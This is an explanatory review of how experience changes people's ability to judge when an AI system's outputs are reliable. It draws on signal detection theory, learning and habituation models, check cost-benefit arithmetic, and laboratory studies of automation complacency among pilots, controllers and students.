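# How experience changes people's ability to judge when an AI is reliable

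## What it means to judge an AI's cues well

People who use AI systems have to decide whether to accept each output, reject it or check it further. The output might be a chatbot's answer to a tax question, a coding assistant's proposed change to a program, or an image classifier's label of a mole as harmless. Few users can check every output, since anyone who could do so easily would hardly need the AI. They rely partly on cues, such as how confident the wording sounds, whether a warning appears under the answer, and whether the answer gives sources. It is much less clear how experience changes the way people read these cues. After months of use, a person may have learned which cues deserve attention, or may have stopped looking at them.

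An AI cue is any feature of an AI's output or interface that a user can take as a sign of how reliable the output is or whether a machine made it. For example, an office worker who starts asking a chatbot questions every workday might see confidence levels on some answers, hedges in others, a standing notice that the chatbot can make mistakes, and a request for approval before it sends an email. Length and fluency are also cues, even though designers didn't intend them to be.

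### What a cue is worth

Cue validity is how well a cue predicts what a user takes it to signal, such as whether the answer is correct. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, use a close equivalent that they call relevance. They adapted their model from psychological accounts of how people judge one another's personalities. In the model, an accurate judgment requires a cue that is relevant and available, and a user who detects it and gives it the right weight. Experience can improve a user's weighting of a cue while making them less likely to detect it. For example, a worker may learn exactly how much weight to give a hedge but no longer notice hedges, and so gain nothing from that knowledge.

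How strongly a cue influences people is a poor guide to whether it shows that an AI is reliable. Earlier experiments reviewed in *U-Lens* (2026) found that hedges, confidence statements and explanations of uncertainty can all shift people's trust, reliance and task performance. Features that deserve no weight can do the same. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was right from its written explanation alone. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even where the extra length did not improve accuracy. Fluency seems to make people worse at judging answers, since evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) recognised errors less well as the answers became more plausible and better written.

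The models that Steyvers and colleagues used (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are old by now, and particular cues may well have become more or less useful since. Such changes complicate any study of experience. When the researchers reworded the explanations so that the hedging matched the model's internal confidence (the probability the model assigned to its own answer), people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones because the cue had improved, not because they had learned anything. So if our office worker does better in June than in January, the reason may be a new version of the chatbot rather than experience.

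Cues to reliability, such as confidence scores, hedges, warnings and approval prompts, bear on whether an output is safe to use. They differ from cues to machine authorship, such as a stock phrase or an oddly even tone, and a person can be excellent at spotting machine prose without knowing whether it is true. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) scores only the ability to identify authorship. Participants labelled their teammates as AI or human, and a correct "AI" label counted as a success regardless of the quality of the teammate's contributions. People also confuse the two kinds of cue. Schlicker and colleagues point out that a human-like manner tends to raise trust, although a developer can give that manner to any system, good or bad.

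### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, and trust calibration is how closely a user's trust in an AI matches its reliability, both case by case and overall. A high or low average level of trust therefore reveals little about calibration. According to *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), what matters is whether users' judgments and behaviour follow the system's actual capability in the conditions they meet. Reliance is acting on the AI's output. Raees and Papangelis (2026) stress in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that reliance can differ from the trust a user reports, because someone who distrusts a system may still have to use it.

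Experimenters do not always separate calibrated trust from appropriate reliance. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers measure both in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often a user follows the AI. Such a count is ambiguous and can be badly misleading.

### Better discrimination or a lower threshold

Suppose the chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. In the first week, the office worker accepts 70 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. Two users start with these same results and use the chatbot for some months, during which its accuracy doesn't change. By the end, user A accepts 76 right answers and 4 wrong ones, while user B accepts 79 right answers and 18 wrong ones.

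| | New user | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 70 | 76 | 79 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 10 | 4 | 18 |
| Errors caught | 10 | 16 | 2 |
| Correct verdicts (of 100) | 80 | 92 | 81 |
| Discrimination, d′ | 1.15 | 2.49 | 0.96 |
| Threshold, c | −0.58 | −0.40 | −1.76 |

A verdict is correct when the user accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. By that measure, both users have improved. B also agrees with the AI far more often, in 97 cases out of 100 compared with the newcomer's 80. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) lists agreement and final accuracy as the usual behavioural measures in this field. B has risen on both, even though B now catches only 2 errors and the newcomer caught 10.

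The last two rows of the table come from signal detection theory, a framework for making decisions from noisy evidence. Each answer seems more or less sound to the user. Right answers seem sounder on average, but some wrong answers seem sounder than some right ones, so the user has to set a minimum and accept any answer above it. This minimum is the acceptance threshold, and it determines how readily the user accepts answers whatever their quality. Discrimination is the user's ability to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, and d′ measures it as the distance between the average impressions of the two, in standard deviations. The threshold can shift while discrimination stays the same.

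Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the formulas. Write H for the share of right answers that the user accepts and F for the share of wrong ones, and let z convert a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2.

For the newcomer, H is 70/80, or 0.875, and F is 10/20, or 0.50, so d′ is 1.15 − 0 = 1.15. For user B, H is 0.9875 and F is 0.90, so d′ is 2.24 − 1.28 = 0.96. A negative c means a user leans towards acceptance, and B leans that way by far the most of the three. In Wixted's own illustration, by contrast, two people have the same d′ on a memory test, but one scores 84% and the other 74% because the lower scorer says yes more easily.

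B has probably not become much worse at telling good answers from bad. A newcomer who kept a d′ of 1.15 and lowered the threshold until 18 errors got through would accept about 79.4 of the right answers, and B accepts 79. The small fall in d′ also depends on a single answer. If B had accepted all 80 right answers, H would be 1, which has no z value. The standard correction, which counts half a rejected right answer instead of none, would then put d′ at 1.22, above the newcomer's. The formula also assumes that impressions from right and wrong answers spread equally widely, and Wixted warns that real data often break that assumption. The example does show a large shift in threshold with no gain in discrimination.

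B's readiness to accept the AI's answers is defensible on performance, because the AI is usually right. Someone who accepted all 100 answers unread would get 80 correct verdicts, as many as the newcomer who checked. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses a signal detection model to show that when an AI is more accurate than the person it advises, accepting its advice more readily raises accuracy, and can do so even if that person is poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Whether this justifies B depends on the stakes. B wrongly accepts 8 more answers than the newcomer and needlessly rejects 9 fewer, so B does worse overall if an accepted error does more than about 1.1 times as much harm as a needless rejection. That is plainly the case for drug doses but may not be for film recommendations. Raees and Papangelis do not count this behaviour as appropriate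 reliance, since the user is only complying with an accurate system. B may have learned the AI's average accuracy but has learned nothing about its cues.

Actual advice-takers often err in the opposite direction. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. When the AI's advice contradicted a person's own judgment, people switched to it in 34% of the cases where it was right and in about 20% of those where it was wrong. In the formula, these rates give a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a threshold that leans towards rejection. This d′ is not comparable with those in the table, because it covers only cases where people had already reached a different answer from the AI's. The data also don't follow anyone over months of use. Still, they show that people have a lot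 of room to learn.

Cues can also affect either people's threshold for relying on an AI or their ability to tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises work by Kim and colleagues in which explanations tended to raise reliance on correct and incorrect answers alike, as a lower threshold would. Sources that readers could verify reduced reliance on incorrect answers and supported reliance on correct ones, which is what we would expect if people could tell them apart better.

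### Calibration in numbers

The newcomer and user A each accept 80 answers from an AI that is right 80 times. Both match the AI's overall reliability perfectly, so overall calibration cannot distinguish the careful reader from the mediocre one. The expected calibration error is a finer measure. To calculate it, the researcher groups the answers by the AI's stated confidence, finds the gap in each group between how often the AI was right and how often the user believed it, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

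Suppose the chatbot marks 60 answers as high confidence, of which 54 are right, and 40 as low confidence, of which 26 are right. A newcomer who ignores the marks and accepts 80% of each group accepts too few of the high-confidence answers, by 10 percentage points, and too many of the low-confidence ones, by 15. The weighted average error is 12 points, even though the newcomer's overall acceptance rate matches the chatbot's overall accuracy of 80%.

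Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, applied this measure to yes-or-no verdicts. A low error then means that people accept answers in each group about as often as those answers are right, which doesn't always produce the most correct verdicts. In the example, even the low-confidence answers are right more often than not, so a user with only the marks to go by would get the most verdicts right by accepting everything, but would have a calibration error of 20 points. Asking people for a probability, as Steyvers and colleagues did in the earlier study, avoids the problem.

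### Four effects that are easily confused

Several well-known effects could turn the newcomer into user B, and writers often confuse them. Habituation is a weakening response to a stimulus that recurs without consequence. By March, for example, the office worker no longer notices the warning about mistakes. The vigilance decrement is the tendency to detect fewer rare events the longer one watches for them, so a reader who checks answers all afternoon misses more errors at five o'clock than at two.

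Automation complacency occurs when people are worse at detecting a system's failures while automation does a task than while they do it themselves. For example, a worker might miss a wrong total that they would have noticed if they had added up the column by hand. Automation bias occurs when people use an automated aid's output instead of searching for information themselves, as when a worker doesn't open a regulation because a chatbot has already summarised it.

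Habituation, the vigilance decrement, complacency and automation bias all lead to uncaught errors, but identifying each one requires a different comparison. For habituation, the comparison is between early and late exposures to the same cue, and for the vigilance decrement it is between early and late stretches of one session. Complacency and automation bias are not defined by change over time, and a person can show either on the first day, so a study that finds much of either does not show that experience makes people's judgment worse.

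### Minutes, weeks and years

Experience can mean very different things. In Li and Steyvers' experiment, it meant 50 judgments in a session with a median length of about nine minutes. After each judgment, participants learned whether the AI's output was right (outcome feedback). The AI was wrong half the time by design, so they encountered about 25 errors and knew of each one. An office worker who reads ten answers a day from an AI that is right 99% of the time would take about 250 days to encounter that many errors, and may never find out about most of them.

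Long error-free stretches also matter because people tend to handle an automated system's first failure worse than its later ones, which is called the first-failure effect. A short experiment with frequent errors gets past the first failure almost at once, but in ordinary use that failure may not come for months.

A field study lasting several weeks can show whether the novelty wears off, but nine minutes is too short. Over years, developers replace the model, which changes its cues. Users may also become less skilled at the task, a concern Berger and colleagues raise. And people whom the AI has let down may stop using it, so that the remaining users no longer represent everyone who started. There is little evidence on experienced users, even for the basic measures. Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 studied novices.

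## What theories of learning, habituation and attention predict

Expectations about experienced users rest largely on theory. Psychologists can explain how people learn from error and how they stop responding to things that keep recurring, and comparing the effort of a check with its benefit suggests when it is worth making. These theories lead to different predictions about an office worker who reads ten chatbot answers a day. The optimistic predictions assume that the worker finds out which answers were wrong, but in everyday use workers often don't.

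### Learning from error

The delta rule is about the simplest account of learning there is. A person holds an expectation, sees what happens, and moves the expectation part of the way towards it. For trust in an AI:

new trust = old trust + learning rate × (outcome − old trust)

Trust here means the user's estimate of the probability that the next answer will be right. The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The learning rate, between 0 and 1, sets how far a single answer moves the estimate.

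If the learning rate is 0.1 and the office worker's trust is 0.90, a right answer raises trust to 0.91 and a wrong one lowers it to 0.81. The fall is nine times the rise because the wrong answer was much more surprising. If the chatbot is right nine times in ten, nine small rises offset one large fall, and trust stays around 0.90, matching the chatbot's accuracy. Trust moves toward this level from any starting point, without the worker having to count right and wrong answers.

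*Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses another form of the same rule to estimate users' trust during a task: new trust = r × outcome + (1 − r) × old trust, where r is the learning rate. A wrong answer scores −1 instead of 0. The rule makes trust an average of past outcomes in which recent ones count most. At a learning rate of 0.1, the last ten answers carry about 65% of the weight.

A user can apply the rule to the AI as a whole or to each cue. If a chatbot's high-confidence answers are right 90% of the time and its low-confidence answers 65% of the time, as in the earlier example, a single running estimate settles near 80%, which is all that user B had learned. Separate estimates settle near 90% and 65%, so a user who keeps them learns how reliable each kind of answer is. Li and Steyvers fitted a model of this kind, in which baseline trust and sensitivity to stated confidence both change after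 every answer.

But cues usually appear together. In the version of the rule that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972, people compare the outcome with what they expected from all the present cues combined, so a cue that adds nothing to the others gains no weight. If the worker already trusts answers that give sources, and a high-confidence mark appears only beside sources, the worker will learn little about the mark, no matter how valid it is.

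The learning rate itself may change with experience. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, models perceived reliability as

(κ × stated reliability + right answers seen) / (κ + all answers seen),

where κ is the number of observed answers that the stated figure is worth to the user. This is the delta rule with a learning rate that shrinks as answers accumulate, and it makes a veteran slow to notice change. Imagine a user who has seen 500 answers, 80% of them right, and ignores the stated figure. The developer then installs a version that is right 95% of the time. After 100 more answers, this user puts the chatbot's accuracy at 82.5%. Someone with a constant rate of 0.1 would on average reach 93% after only 20, but would pay for that quickness in steadiness. Even with an AI that never changed from 80%, such a person's trust would typically stray about nine points either way.

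### Kind and wicked environments

The delta rule produces skill only if a cue predicts the outcome and the learner finds out what the outcome was. Kahneman and Klein (2009) reached much the same conclusion about professionals in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Kahneman had studied errors of judgment and Klein the skilled intuitions of fire commanders, so they expected to disagree. But they agreed that intuition becomes skilled when the environment offers valid cues and people get long practice with rapid, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care learned to spot infections before blood tests showed them. Experts on world politics who forecast years ahead did no better than newspaper readers, because they had no cues that predicted the outcome.

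Kahneman and Klein expect people to find simple, valid cues where such cues exist, if they have enough experience and quick feedback. Some uses of AI meet these conditions. A programmer who runs an assistant's code may see within seconds that it fails, but an office worker who relies on a chatbot's tax answer may hear about a mistake two years later, or never. The same person could therefore become good at judging when a coding assistant is reliable and remain poor at judging when a chatbot is. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm among professionals. They also warn that people's confidence in their own judgment is an unreliable sign of its accuracy, so a long-time user's belief that they can tell when a chatbot is wrong is weak evidence unless a record of their past judgments supports it.

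Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, describe how experience can mislead. Feedback in a kind environment is accurate, plentiful and directly relevant to the person's judgment, while in a wicked environment it is poor, misleading or missing. They give the example of an early 20th-century New York physician who was famous for diagnosing typhoid early. He felt patients' tongues before announcing his forecast, and he was always right because his hands were spreading the disease. A chatbot user who asks "are you sure?" and takes the reply as confirmation has a milder form of the same problem.

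Hogarth and colleagues compare the setting where people learn with the one where they apply what they have learned. Random differences between the two make learning harder, but the environment is still kind. Systematic differences make it wicked, and then a larger sample may not help. A personnel manager who hires only applicants with high test scores never finds out how the others would have performed. A worker who checks only odd-looking answers never learns how often the plausible ones are wrong. An unannounced change in the applicant pool also misleads the manager, and a chatbot update misleads the worker if it removes the clumsy errors that used to signal an unreliable answer. A changing environment can still be kind if the change follows a pattern people can learn, as the seasons do, but chatbot updates seldom follow one.

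Hogarth and Soyer suggest building kind learning environments on purpose. When they let people watch the outcomes of random processes one after another, those people judged probabilities quite accurately on problems that people usually get wrong. An employer could do something similar with a few hundred chatbot answers by showing staff each answer, asking whether they think it is right, and then telling them whether it was.

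### Getting used to a cue

Habituation needs only repetition, not feedback of this sort. The neuroscientists Richard Thompson and Alden Spencer described its properties in 1966, and Florida State University's *Characteristics of Habituation* lists nine of them. In *Habituation revisited* (2009), Rankin, Abrams and colleagues substantially revised only a few of the classic properties and added one about long-lasting habituation.

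The response to a repeated stimulus usually falls along a negative exponential curve, so most of the loss comes in the first few exposures. It falls faster when the stimulus is frequent or weak. A line of small grey type under every answer, warning that the chatbot can make mistakes, is nearly as frequent and as weak as a warning can be. If the stimulus stops for a while, the response recovers at least in part, so a worker back from a two-week holiday may notice the grey line again. But the response fades faster after each recovery. Further exposures still add to habituation after the response has reached zero, which can delay recovery, and some effects last for days or weeks.

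Habituation also spreads to stimuli that resemble the familiar one. In an online experiment, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, found that people who had clicked through routine notifications paid less attention to a security warning they had not seen before. This spread is probably the main danger with AI cues. The grey line appears under right and wrong answers alike, so it doesn't help tell them apart, and a worker loses nothing by ignoring it. But the worker may then also ignore a rare and specific warning in the same grey type, such as a notice that the chatbot could not find the regulation it was asked about.

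Changing how a familiar stimulus looks should restore some of the lost response, since the response recovers more the less a new stimulus resembles the old one. Changing the surroundings may also help. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviews evidence that habituation can be tied to the context in which it developed. A strong, unrelated stimulus also revives the response to a familiar one, but this effect weakens with repetition.

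Gershman (2024), in *Habituation as optimal filtering*, explains all this as sensible learning about threats. In the model, an organism estimates how strong a signal really is, keeps track of how uncertain the estimate is, and responds according to the probability that the true strength exceeds a danger threshold:

response = Φ[(estimate − threshold) / uncertainty],

where Φ converts a position on the normal curve into a probability. Let the estimate stay one unit below the threshold while repetition cuts the uncertainty from one unit to half a unit. The response falls from 16% to about 2%. A user need not come to think the warning any milder, only become surer that it is harmless. Signals above the threshold have the opposite effect, and responses to them grow with repetition.

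Gershman's model also fits a finding about spacing. Frequent stimuli weaken a response faster, but the response also recovers faster once they stop. When an experimenter later gave every subject the same test, those given widely spaced stimuli responded less than those given closely spaced ones. If the same is true of people using software, a warning seen once a day for months could lose its effect for longer than one seen thirty times in an afternoon. An experiment that lasts an afternoon would miss this.

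Some unthinking clicks come from habit rather than habituation. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), which measured habituation with brain scans and eye tracking, distinguishes it from habit, a learned act that has become automatic because it served some purpose. A worker who approves every email a chatbot drafts may see the approval prompt clearly and click out of habit, in which case changing the prompt's colour might not help.

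### When a check is worth its cost

A user who notices a cue still has to decide whether to check the answer. Checking takes time, and a sensible user checks when

perceived error rate × chance that a check finds the error × loss from an error > cost of a check.

Suppose that the office worker's chatbot is wrong in 10% of its answers, that an uncaught error takes 100 minutes to repair later, and that a check takes 2 minutes and finds 80% of errors. A check then saves 0.10 × 0.80 × 100 = 8 minutes on average, four times as long as it takes. If the error rate fell below 2.5%, checking would take more time than it saved. Valid cues make this rule much more useful, because they let the worker apply a different error rate to each answer and check the ones most likely to be wrong.

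Trattner's model uses a smoother version of the rule. Users become less likely to check an answer as perceived reliability or the effort of checking rises, and more likely to check as they gain confidence in their own ability to judge evidence. The model also assumes that users get a correct explanation from an independent source after every answer, so perceived reliability moves towards the share of verdicts that were right. Trattner has so far tested the model only in simulations, and its assumption of full feedback is far more realistic for a classroom than for an office.

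### Errors that nobody notices

Without such feedback, the worker learns of an error only by finding it. An undetected error looks like a success, and most people would count it as one. The perceived error rate is then the true rate multiplied by the share of answers checked and by the chance that a check finds the error. If the true rate is 10%, and the worker checks half the answers with an 80% chance of finding each error, the perceived rate is 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 4%.

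| Share of answers checked | Perceived error rate | What a check seems to be worth | What a check is really worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8% | 6.40 | 8 |
| Half | 4% | 3.20 | 8 |
| One in five | 1.6% | 1.28 | 8 |
| None | 0% | 0 | 8 |

Above about 31% of answers, a check seems to be worth more than the 2 it costs. The worker therefore keeps checking at 50%, but seems to have every reason to stop at 20%.

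A busy fortnight could be enough to push a worker's perceived error rate below 2.5%, the point at which checking no longer seems worthwhile. Suppose the worker updates that rate by the delta rule, with a learning rate of 0.01, and a deadline reduces the checks from half the answers to a fifth. On average, the perceived rate falls from 4% to below 2.5% after about 98 answers, or ten working days. When the deadline passes, the worker's own experience then makes returning to the old routine seem unjustified. But for every 100 answers, checking them all costs 400 in total, made up of 200 for the checks and 200 for the two errors that get through, while checking none lets through ten errors that cost 1,000.

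If the chatbot improved until only 1% of its answers were wrong, a check would be worth 0.01 × 0.80 × 100 = 0.80, less than half its cost, and stopping would be right. Per 100 answers, checking everything would cost 220 and checking nothing would cost 100. But a worker who stopped checking when 10% of answers were wrong has the same record, showing no errors, as one who stopped at 1%, so neither can learn from it whether stopping was wise. An observer who sees only that they have stopped can't tell either. The psychologist Neville Moray raised a similar objection to studies of automation complacency.

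Telling users the true error rate helps only for a time. A worker might be told, correctly, that 10% of answers are wrong, and give that statement the weight of 50 observed answers. If the worker has time to check one answer in five and counts unnoticed errors as successes, then under Trattner's formula they would perceive an error rate below 2.5% after about 417 answers, or roughly two months, even though the true rate is still 10%.

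Feedback from errors that come to light later helps more. If over a quarter of the uncaught errors eventually surfaced, through a complaint or a returned form, even a worker who had stopped checking would perceive an error rate above 2.5% and start checking again. Whether a worker falls into the trap also depends on how they count errors. A worker who chose answers to check at random and counted only those would find errors in 8% of them, however few they checked, and could correct for the errors that checks miss. But people rarely choose at random. A user of the chatbot with confidence marks might check every low-confidence answer and no others. They would find errors in 28% of the low-confidence answers and, having checked none of the high-confidence ones, may well conclude that a high-confidence mark guarantees a correct answer. Yet 10% of the high-confidence answers are wrong, and at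 the costs above each is worth checking.

Workers may also get worse at checking. In Trattner's model, each check strengthens the worker's memory of the rule it applied, the memory fades between uses, and reading an explanation without checking adds much less. A worker who is out of practice finds fewer of the errors in the answers they check. If a check found only 40% of errors, even someone who checked every answer would perceive a 4% error rate and value a check at 1.60, less than its cost, though it would be worth 4. Trattner infers that an assistant known to err may leave its users better judges than one that is always right.

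### Giving up on a tool

Missing feedback can also keep trust too low. A user who abandons a chatbot after a few bad answers sees no more outcomes, so under the delta rule their estimate of its reliability stays the same, even if the developer later cuts the error rate by three quarters. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and afterwards avoids cold ones too.

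People can form a lasting low opinion of a tool that is usually right. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time, about 8% of new users will get two or more errors in their first five answers. Those who quit at that point keep their low opinion, while those who stay see the share of correct answers rise. Denrell (2020) proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that this bias arises even if people only use an option less when they think less of it, because they then gather less of the evidence that would correct them.

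Denrell's learners correct their overestimates because they keep choosing the options they overrate and see how these turn out. AI users often can't do this, because accepting a chatbot's answer doesn't reveal whether it was right. Someone who trusts a chatbot too much can therefore use it every day for a year and remain as mistaken as someone who gave it up in the first week.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

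Several of these mechanisms can lead long-time users to let errors through, but what would make those users more careful depends on the mechanism. If a break from the AI or a redesigned warning restores their attention, habituation is the likely explanation. If they become more careful only after discovering past errors, they had probably underestimated the error rate.

| | Feedback | A break from use | Rare errors | A change of appearance |
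|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-driven learning | Brings trust and the weight of each cue towards their true values | Leaves trust as it was | Trust creeps up between errors and drops sharply at each one | No effect unless the user treats the new look as a new cue |
| Habituation | Not needed; the response fades when nothing follows the cue | The response partly recovers, then fades faster | Most warnings lead to nothing, so even a valid one loses its effect | The response returns, more so the greater the change |
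| Cost-benefit checking | Users check more after they learn of errors | No effect unless the cost of checking changes | Checking stops below a break-even rate, 2.5% in the example | No effect unless checking becomes easier or harder |
| Missing feedback | Late news of errors lowers trust that had drifted too high | No correction, even if the tool has improved | The perceived error rate sinks towards zero | No effect |

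## Laboratory studies of people monitoring automation

Psychologists studied how well people monitor mostly reliable automation long before offices had chatbots. Participants watched simulated cockpits and control rooms, where a fault showed up as a gauge needle out of place. The experimenters decided when the automation would fail, so they could count every failure that a participant missed, which an employer would struggle to do with chatbot answers.

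### Watching the gauges

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. Participants kept a drifting marker on target and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic routine monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. Participants were supposed to catch the faults it missed. The share of faults the routine caught stayed constant, at either a high or a low level, for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others.

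Participants caught 82% of the routine's failures when its reliability varied and 33% when it stayed constant. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes. When participants only had to watch the gauges, they caught nearly every failure, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. Evidently they could read the gauges but missed failures because the other two tasks competed for their attention.

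*Monitoring Performance and Mental Workload in an Automated System* (Singh, Singh and Saha, 2007) reports a similar comparison with 80 non-pilots. One automated routine corrected 87.5% of engine faults in every ten-minute block, and the other alternated between 87.5% and 56.25%. Participants caught 40.9% of automation failures under the constant routine and 59.1% under the varying one. Over the hour, detection fell by 23% to 40% under the constant routine and by about 5% under the varying one.

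The varying routine also failed more often. If each block had 16 engine faults, the smallest number that fits the percentages, the varying routine failed 27 times in the hour and the constant routine 12 times. More failures give people more reminders to look, but that can't fully explain the advantage of people with the varying routine, because some of the constant routines in the 1993 experiment had low reliability too. People with the varying routine also raised more false alarms, so part of their advantage may have come from being more willing to report a failure rather than better at recognizing one.

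Real equipment rarely fails several times an hour, so in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) let the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. About half of the participants who had several tasks caught the failure, and fewer caught it when it came in the last ten minutes than in the first ten. People who had only the complex monitoring task were equally good at catching it early and late in the session.

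Detection fell over time among people with several tasks, but also among people who had only a simple monitoring task. Half an hour of watching can evidently wear down attention even when no other work competes for it, an effect known as the vigilance decrement. Growing confidence in the automation could also explain why people with several tasks did worse later on, but their late misses don't show that they had learned to trust the machine too much.

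Handing the task back to the person can restore some of the lost attention. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested two ways to decide when people should temporarily take over from the automation. One was based on a model of when a change would help, and the other on how well the person was monitoring. Both improved monitoring. The nearest office equivalent might be a rule that staff answer every twentieth tax question themselves before looking at the chatbot's answer.

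Pilots' own reports also point to competing tasks. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, describes an analysis by Jones and Endsley of 143 aviation incidents from 1986 to 1992. Crews lost track of their situation mainly because they failed to monitor it, most often because another task distracted them. The analysis treated over-reliance on automation as a separate category.

### Pilots, controllers and hours of practice

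An earlier study led by Indramani Singh (1998) tested pilots on the flight simulation and found that they, like students new to it, were worse at catching failures when the automation's reliability was constant. Pilots monitor instruments for a living, so the students' difficulty may not have come only from not knowing how to divide their attention.

Air traffic controllers were no less prone to the effect. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced, fully qualified controllers an aid that warned of aircraft on conflicting paths. When the aid worked, the controllers performed better and reported less mental workload. When it failed to warn of one conflict, they were less likely to notice that conflict than when they had no aid. Eye-movement recordings showed that controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar less often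 with the aid than without it.

Even experts can follow wrong advice when it contradicts what they feel. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, review an experiment in which Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. The pilots made more correct decisions when the advice was correct, but when it was wrong they did worse than pilots without any aid, even though the aircraft's movement contradicted the advice. Expertise still has some value. Manzey and colleagues also cite a study by Schriver and others in which experts paid more attention to the relevant cues when something had failed, and people who paid more attention to those cues made more accurate decisions.

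The pilots and controllers were veterans of their jobs, but most were new to the automation in the experiment. An experienced controller knows what a conflict looks like on radar but not when an unfamiliar aid will miss one. An accountant who starts using a chatbot is in the same position. These experiments show that professional skill does not protect people from missing an aid's failures, but they can't show what effect years of using the same aid would have.

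Researchers have also directly varied how much practice people get, though only by minutes. In a 2001 experiment by Singh, Sharma and Parasuraman, up to 60 minutes of practice at doing the tasks by hand did not reduce complacency. Singh, Singh and Saha gave participants either 30 or 60 minutes of practice with the automation switched on. Those with 60 minutes caught 50.8% of the automation's failures, about the same as the 49.1% caught by those with 30 minutes. The longer practice did help people respond faster and manage fuel better.

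Detection rates in the 2007 experiment varied widely between individuals. The standard deviation was 34 to 37 percentage points in every group, so some people caught nearly everything and others almost nothing. The experimenters had also told participants to attend to the tracking and fuel tasks, so a participant could have scored low partly because they followed instructions.

Longer experience may make monitoring worse. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports two studies in which people flew manually while watching several aircraft displays over three sessions. Detection got worse as participants gained experience with the system, and it was also worse when the system was more reliable and when the monitoring task was harder. Because the decline ran across sessions, fatigue within a single sitting is less likely to explain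 it than it is to explain the late misses by Molloy and Parasuraman's participants.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies like these in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency affects both novices and experts and that simple practice cannot overcome it. The evidence fits that conclusion but is limited, because "simple practice" mostly meant an hour or less with a machine whose failures people had little reason to study.

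Practice can also make checking more efficient. In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An alarm came on when something broke. For three quarters of the students, an automated aid then offered a diagnosis, which they could check by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs to see each reading for ten seconds. The rest diagnosed faults themselves. All the students also had to record carbon dioxide levels every minute and respond to a connection signal.

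Over three blocks with the aid, students checked fewer of the readings that were merely useful, but kept checking about 93.5% of those they needed to confirm a diagnosis. The total number of checks fell mostly because the students had learned which readings mattered, though the total alone would have looked like growing carelessness. They also kept improving at diagnosing faults by hand, about as much as students who had never had the aid.

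But students checked the diagnosis less thoroughly when they also had to intervene in the system to test it. They looked at 91.1% of the necessary information in these cases, compared with 97.6% when two readings were enough. Students whose aid carried out the whole repair once they approved it were the most likely to skip these interventions. They also gained less skill than the others at keeping the system stable by hand.

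### What people learn from a failure

When the aid in this experiment gave its first wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 students using it followed the advice. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. Following wrong advice is called a commission error, while doing nothing because the aid has raised no alarm is called an omission error.

Comparing aided students with unaided ones shows the harm done by the aid, but testing for a first-failure effect requires comparing people's first failure with a later one. Manzey and colleagues made this second comparison in their second experiment, which Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had already reported in a 2010 conference paper, *Misuse of automation*. They gave 88 engineering students about four hours of training in diagnosing faults by hand, tested them on another day, and admitted only those who passed. The researchers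 told all the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always check its diagnoses. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis in the main session was wrong. Every student then received five or twenty correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one.

| Students who followed the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
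|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 |

About 20% of the students without an earlier failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with under 5% of those who had experienced one. The difference is statistically significant, but it rests on only 11 errors, so the true benefit could be much smaller or larger. It is still good evidence for a first-failure effect, because chance decided which students experienced the early failure. The result also shows that a general warning achieves little. Every student had been told that the aid could be wrong, yet one in five of those who had only this warning followed the bad advice.

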